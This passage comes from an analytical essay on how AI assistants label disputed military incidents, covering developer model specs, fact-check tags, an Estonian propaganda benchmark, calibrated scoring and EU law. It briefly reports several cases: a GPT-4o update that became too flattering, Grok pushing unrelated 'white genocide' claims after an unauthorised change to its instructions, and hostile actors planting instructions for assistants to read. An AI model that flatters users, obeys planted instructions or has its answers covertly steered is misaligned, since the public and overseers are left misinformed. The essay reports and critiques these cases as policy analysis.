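Too much caution can also mislead people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedging a correct answer made some people reject it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that rejecting correct AI answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones, although researchers have studied the first error less.

In a conflict, this error can favour one side. When a government denies something it did, it benefits from any answer that leaves its responsibility open. If people conclude that nobody can know what happened, the government doesn't have to persuade them of another explanation. Some of the Russian and Belarusian stories about the drones over Poland contradicted one another, but an effort to create doubt doesn't need consistent stories. An assistant that listed a Russian attack, a Ukrainian provocation and a navigation error as three unproved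 possibilities would have helped that effort, even if it cited a source for each.

The same can happen when the responsible government is Western. After newspapers reported the American military's preliminary finding on the Minab school strike, an answer that still called the matter unclear would have protected the US government by discounting what its own investigators had found.

None of these experiments measured whether cautious answers help one side in a war, so the size of the risk is unknown, and it varies by case. After the Przewodów explosion in 2022, waiting a day before blaming anyone would have helped Russia, but that would have been fair because the missile was probably Ukrainian, so an assistant can't choose the right amount of caution by asking who benefits from it.

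An assistant can tie each expression of doubt to a particular question and drop it once there is enough evidence to answer that question. It can also hold denials to the same standard as accusations. If it points out that a minister blamed a neighbouring country without evidence, it should also point out when that country denies the accusation without evidence.

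## Company rules, outside audits and law

An assistant won't attribute disputed labels consistently unless its developer trains or instructs it to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all published documents on how their assistants should handle contested subjects. These mostly concern political controversy in general, so applying them to an unexplained explosion or a disputed patrol takes some interpretation.

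### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is the most detailed of these company rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a post of 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one. A person in Tallinn whose earlier chats showed hostility to Russia should therefore get the same account of a broken cable as anyone else.

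The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific about labels. On controversial topics, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source. It should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and it must not steer users through "selective emphasis". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

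In the hypothetical port explosion, these rules would favour "explosion" over "attack". But the exception for cited sources would let the assistant write "attack" if it linked to any newspaper that had used the word. The rule about proportion would also work poorly in the first hours, when there is little evidence to weigh. The assistant would have to rely on how widely people accept each view, and the most widely accepted view may be the one a minister stated first.

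Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should use neutral terms and give balanced information on contested questions, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should give several points of view on political topics unless the user wants only one. xAI has published Grok's standing instructions since May 2025. A July 2025 version told Grok to find sources representing all parties for questions about current events, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased.

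| Developer | What its rules imply for a disputed label | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use a neutral word or attribute the loaded one | Which words are subjective, and how good a cited source must be |
| Anthropic | Use neutral terms while the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly once it is clear | When the evidence about a new event becomes clear |
| Google | Present several points of view | Whether a government's bare denial deserves equal space |
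| xAI | Search for sources from every party | How to weigh an anonymous post against an established newsroom |

For the patrols east of Taiwan, all four sets of rules suggest attributing the word "routine" to Beijing and reporting Taipei's objection. They give less guidance on questions such as whether a partial quarantine has become a blockade. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A disputed blockade would be a good one to add.

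Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of compliance with such rules, describes significant gaps and gives an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become too flattering, which would make it more likely to accept the premise of a leading question.

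A change to an assistant's standing instructions can affect its answers faster than retraining. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and afterwards began publishing them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promised never to use such instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Outsiders would struggle to check this without seeing the instructions, and a well-meant instruction could still favour one side.

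### Making fact-checks easier to find

Even an assistant that follows good rules needs reliable pages to retrieve. Fact-checkers can add ClaimReview tags to their articles to identify the claim, the publisher of the check and the verdict in a form computers can read. For the Minab school strike, the claim might be "This video shows Peshawar in 2014" and the verdict "false". The verdict can be any short text, so a fact-checker could write "not yet established".

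The tags don't guarantee that an assistant will use the article, or that the verdict is right, since anyone can add them to a page. Google also stopped displaying them in its ordinary search results in 2025. ASL19 warns that hostile actors are already planting content and instructions to influence assistants' answers, so a system that accepted every tagged page would be easy to abuse.

Some fact-checkers also block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they did this and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. If the other answers were accurate, the true share is between about 15% and 37%. Even 37% is about half the share that BuzzStream found for major news sites, so assistants can probably reach fact-checkers more easily than most large newspapers.

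An organisation that doesn't want to give its work away as training material can reasonably block AI crawlers, but it can often do this and still allow search. OpenAI, for example, uses separate crawlers for the two purposes, so a website can block only the one for training. Checking this setting is one of the easiest improvements available.

It would help less in the first hours. Most of the errors Full Fact recorded came before it published its article on the claim. Until then, an assistant has to rely on early news reports and official statements, such as a cable operator's confirmation of a fault.

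### Testing answers about unexplained events

One of the most relevant public tests measures how well AI models resist Russian propaganda. The Institute of the Estonian Language released it in June 2026 with funding from Estonia's government. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages. The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives and came in neutral, biased and manipulative versions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the answer repeated Russian talking points.

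Claude models took the top places, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* puts the French company Mistral's model 47th. The judge was also a Claude model and may prefer answers that resemble its own, so Claude's lead deserves some caution. Specialists at Propastop, an Estonian group that studies propaganda, validated its judgments, which makes a large error less likely. A preference for Claude's style also would not easily explain why Nvidia's and Alibaba's models came next.

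A model with a high score on this test may still handle some countries' claims poorly. Two older Qwen models were especially uneven when a scenario involved China, as the fourth section described. The aggregator gentic.news reports that the institute tested the models without retrieval. If so, the results mostly reflect what the models learned in training, and that knowledge is of little use for an event that happened this morning.

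A bigger problem is that the test could penalise accurate answers about new events. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) quotes the test's aim as avoiding positions on "topics that the Russian Federation uses in its strategic narratives". That is sensible for well-documented falsehoods, but a government that often lies can still be right about a new event. Russia denied firing the missile that hit Przewodów in 2022, and the missile was probably Ukrainian. If testers had treated that denial as propaganda on the first evening, they would have penalised the more accurate answer.

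A test for unexplained events shouldn't simply wait for the truth and then check who guessed it. Suppose that the evidence three hours after an explosion supports a 60% chance that it was an attack. One assistant states that it was an attack, which amounts to a probability of 100%, and another gives a 60% chance. A common way to score them is the squared error:

error = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if it was an attack and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better.

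| | It was an attack | It was not an attack | Average over many similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it was an attack | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Gives a 60% chance | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The careful assistant does better over many events, but the careless one gets a perfect score if the test covers only one explosion and it turns out to be an attack. Serious military incidents are rare, so luck would strongly influence any ranking based on outcomes.

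Testers could instead score an answer against what was known when the assistant gave it. They would save official statements, verified images and news reports hour by hour. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome would mark the answer to each of the four questions from the first section as established, disputed or unknown. The assistant would lose points for claiming more or less than this record supported. "A drone hit the house in Wyryki" would have lost points on 12 September 2025, although many news outlets had reported it. "Nobody knows who hit the school in Minab" would have been acceptable on 1 March 2026 but not on 12 March, after newspapers had reported the military's preliminary finding.

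The testers would also need to record what ordinary users see. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a method that would suit a crisis. Just before the American midterm elections, 160 people in five states put the same questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the partisan slant of each answer. Comparing the two settings shows how memory affects the answers, which a test through a programming interface would miss. For a military event, researchers would have to recruit people in advance, in several countries and languages, and have them ask the questions at fixed times.

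When people agree on the facts but dispute the label, expert reviewers can't settle which label is fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. If, in a hypothetical survey about a Chinese patrol, one answer satisfied 85% of Taiwanese readers and 20% of Chinese readers, while another satisfied 60% of each, the method would choose the second.

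That could work for choosing between "patrol" and "harassment", and researchers could test such wording before a crisis. It would be a poor way to decide which facts to include, because if one public believed a false denial, an answer could win that public's approval by leaving out the evidence against it.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in bringing assistants under existing law. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* puts ChatGPT's figure at 159 million. The extra duties that come with designation take effect by January 2027, so they did not yet apply to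 ChatGPT in early December 2026.

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that the act can cover AI models when they are part of a service already designated under it. That seems to include Grok's replies on X and the AI Overviews in Google Search, since the Commission designated both services in 2023. The August decision did not cover Claude or the standalone Gemini app.

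A designated service must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to civic discourse and public security. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to some data, which could help with the tests described above. These duties do not make it illegal to call an accident an attack. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

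The DSA has two provisions for crises. Under Article 36, the Commission can act on a recommendation from the board of national regulators when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. It can require a designated service to assess whether it is contributing to the threat, reduce any contribution and report back. The company chooses the specific measures. The Commission must publish its decision, which lasts up to three months unless extended. Two broken telecom cables might not meet the Article 36 standard, and a quarantine of Taiwan might not either unless it threatened security in Europe. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which can include displaying government information prominently.

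The United States has no comparable federal law, and the First Amendment would make it very hard for the government to order a company to use or avoid a label. A July 2025 executive order calls for truthful and ideologically neutral models, but it covers only those that federal agencies buy. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, sets general principles and mostly assigns tasks to government agencies. It doesn't specify how companies' assistants should describe a Chinese patrol.

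### If governments could choose the words

A government that could steer assistants' wording in a crisis could frame the event for the public, and it would usually have an interest in how the event was classified. In Entman's cascade model, officials already supply many of the labels that reach the public. If they also controlled assistants, they could repeat a label in millions of private conversations and remove one place where people might see it challenged.

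Even a duty to display official information could cause harm. If an assistant had been required to put the Polish foreign ministry's first statement about Przewodów at the top of its answer, it would have reinforced a mistaken attribution hours before officials began to correct it.

Companies can steer answers too, as the change to Grok's instructions showed, so leaving everything to them doesn't remove the problem. A government could require a company to keep records, correct errors and allow audits without telling it what to call an event.

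Publishing every government request would make steering easier to detect. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises further transparency about significant changes to a model's behaviour, including those made because of local laws. Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing this promise did not change in 2026. But a government could order a company to keep a request secret, and a notice published a month later would come too late for anyone deciding whether to support retaliation. A legal duty to publish within hours would be stronger than a company's promise, at least in countries where courts would enforce it.

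Independent review also has to be fast. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in early March 2022, and its General Court rejected a challenge to the ban from RT's French branch in late July. Nearly five months is quick for a court but much too slow for a crisis that lasts a week. A judge on call could review an order within a day, though with little evidence about the event.

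Rules set before a crisis would leave less for a judge to decide. A rule could require assistants to say who applied each disputed label, including when it was the home government, until investigators had published evidence. Officials couldn't tailor that rule to an event that hadn't happened, but they could still decide when a crisis had begun. In 2022 Taiwan's communications regulator proposed letting agencies ask courts to restrict online content and have platforms attach warnings to it. Critics feared censorship, and the regulator shelved the plan within months, even though the government faced a real threat from Chinese disinformation.
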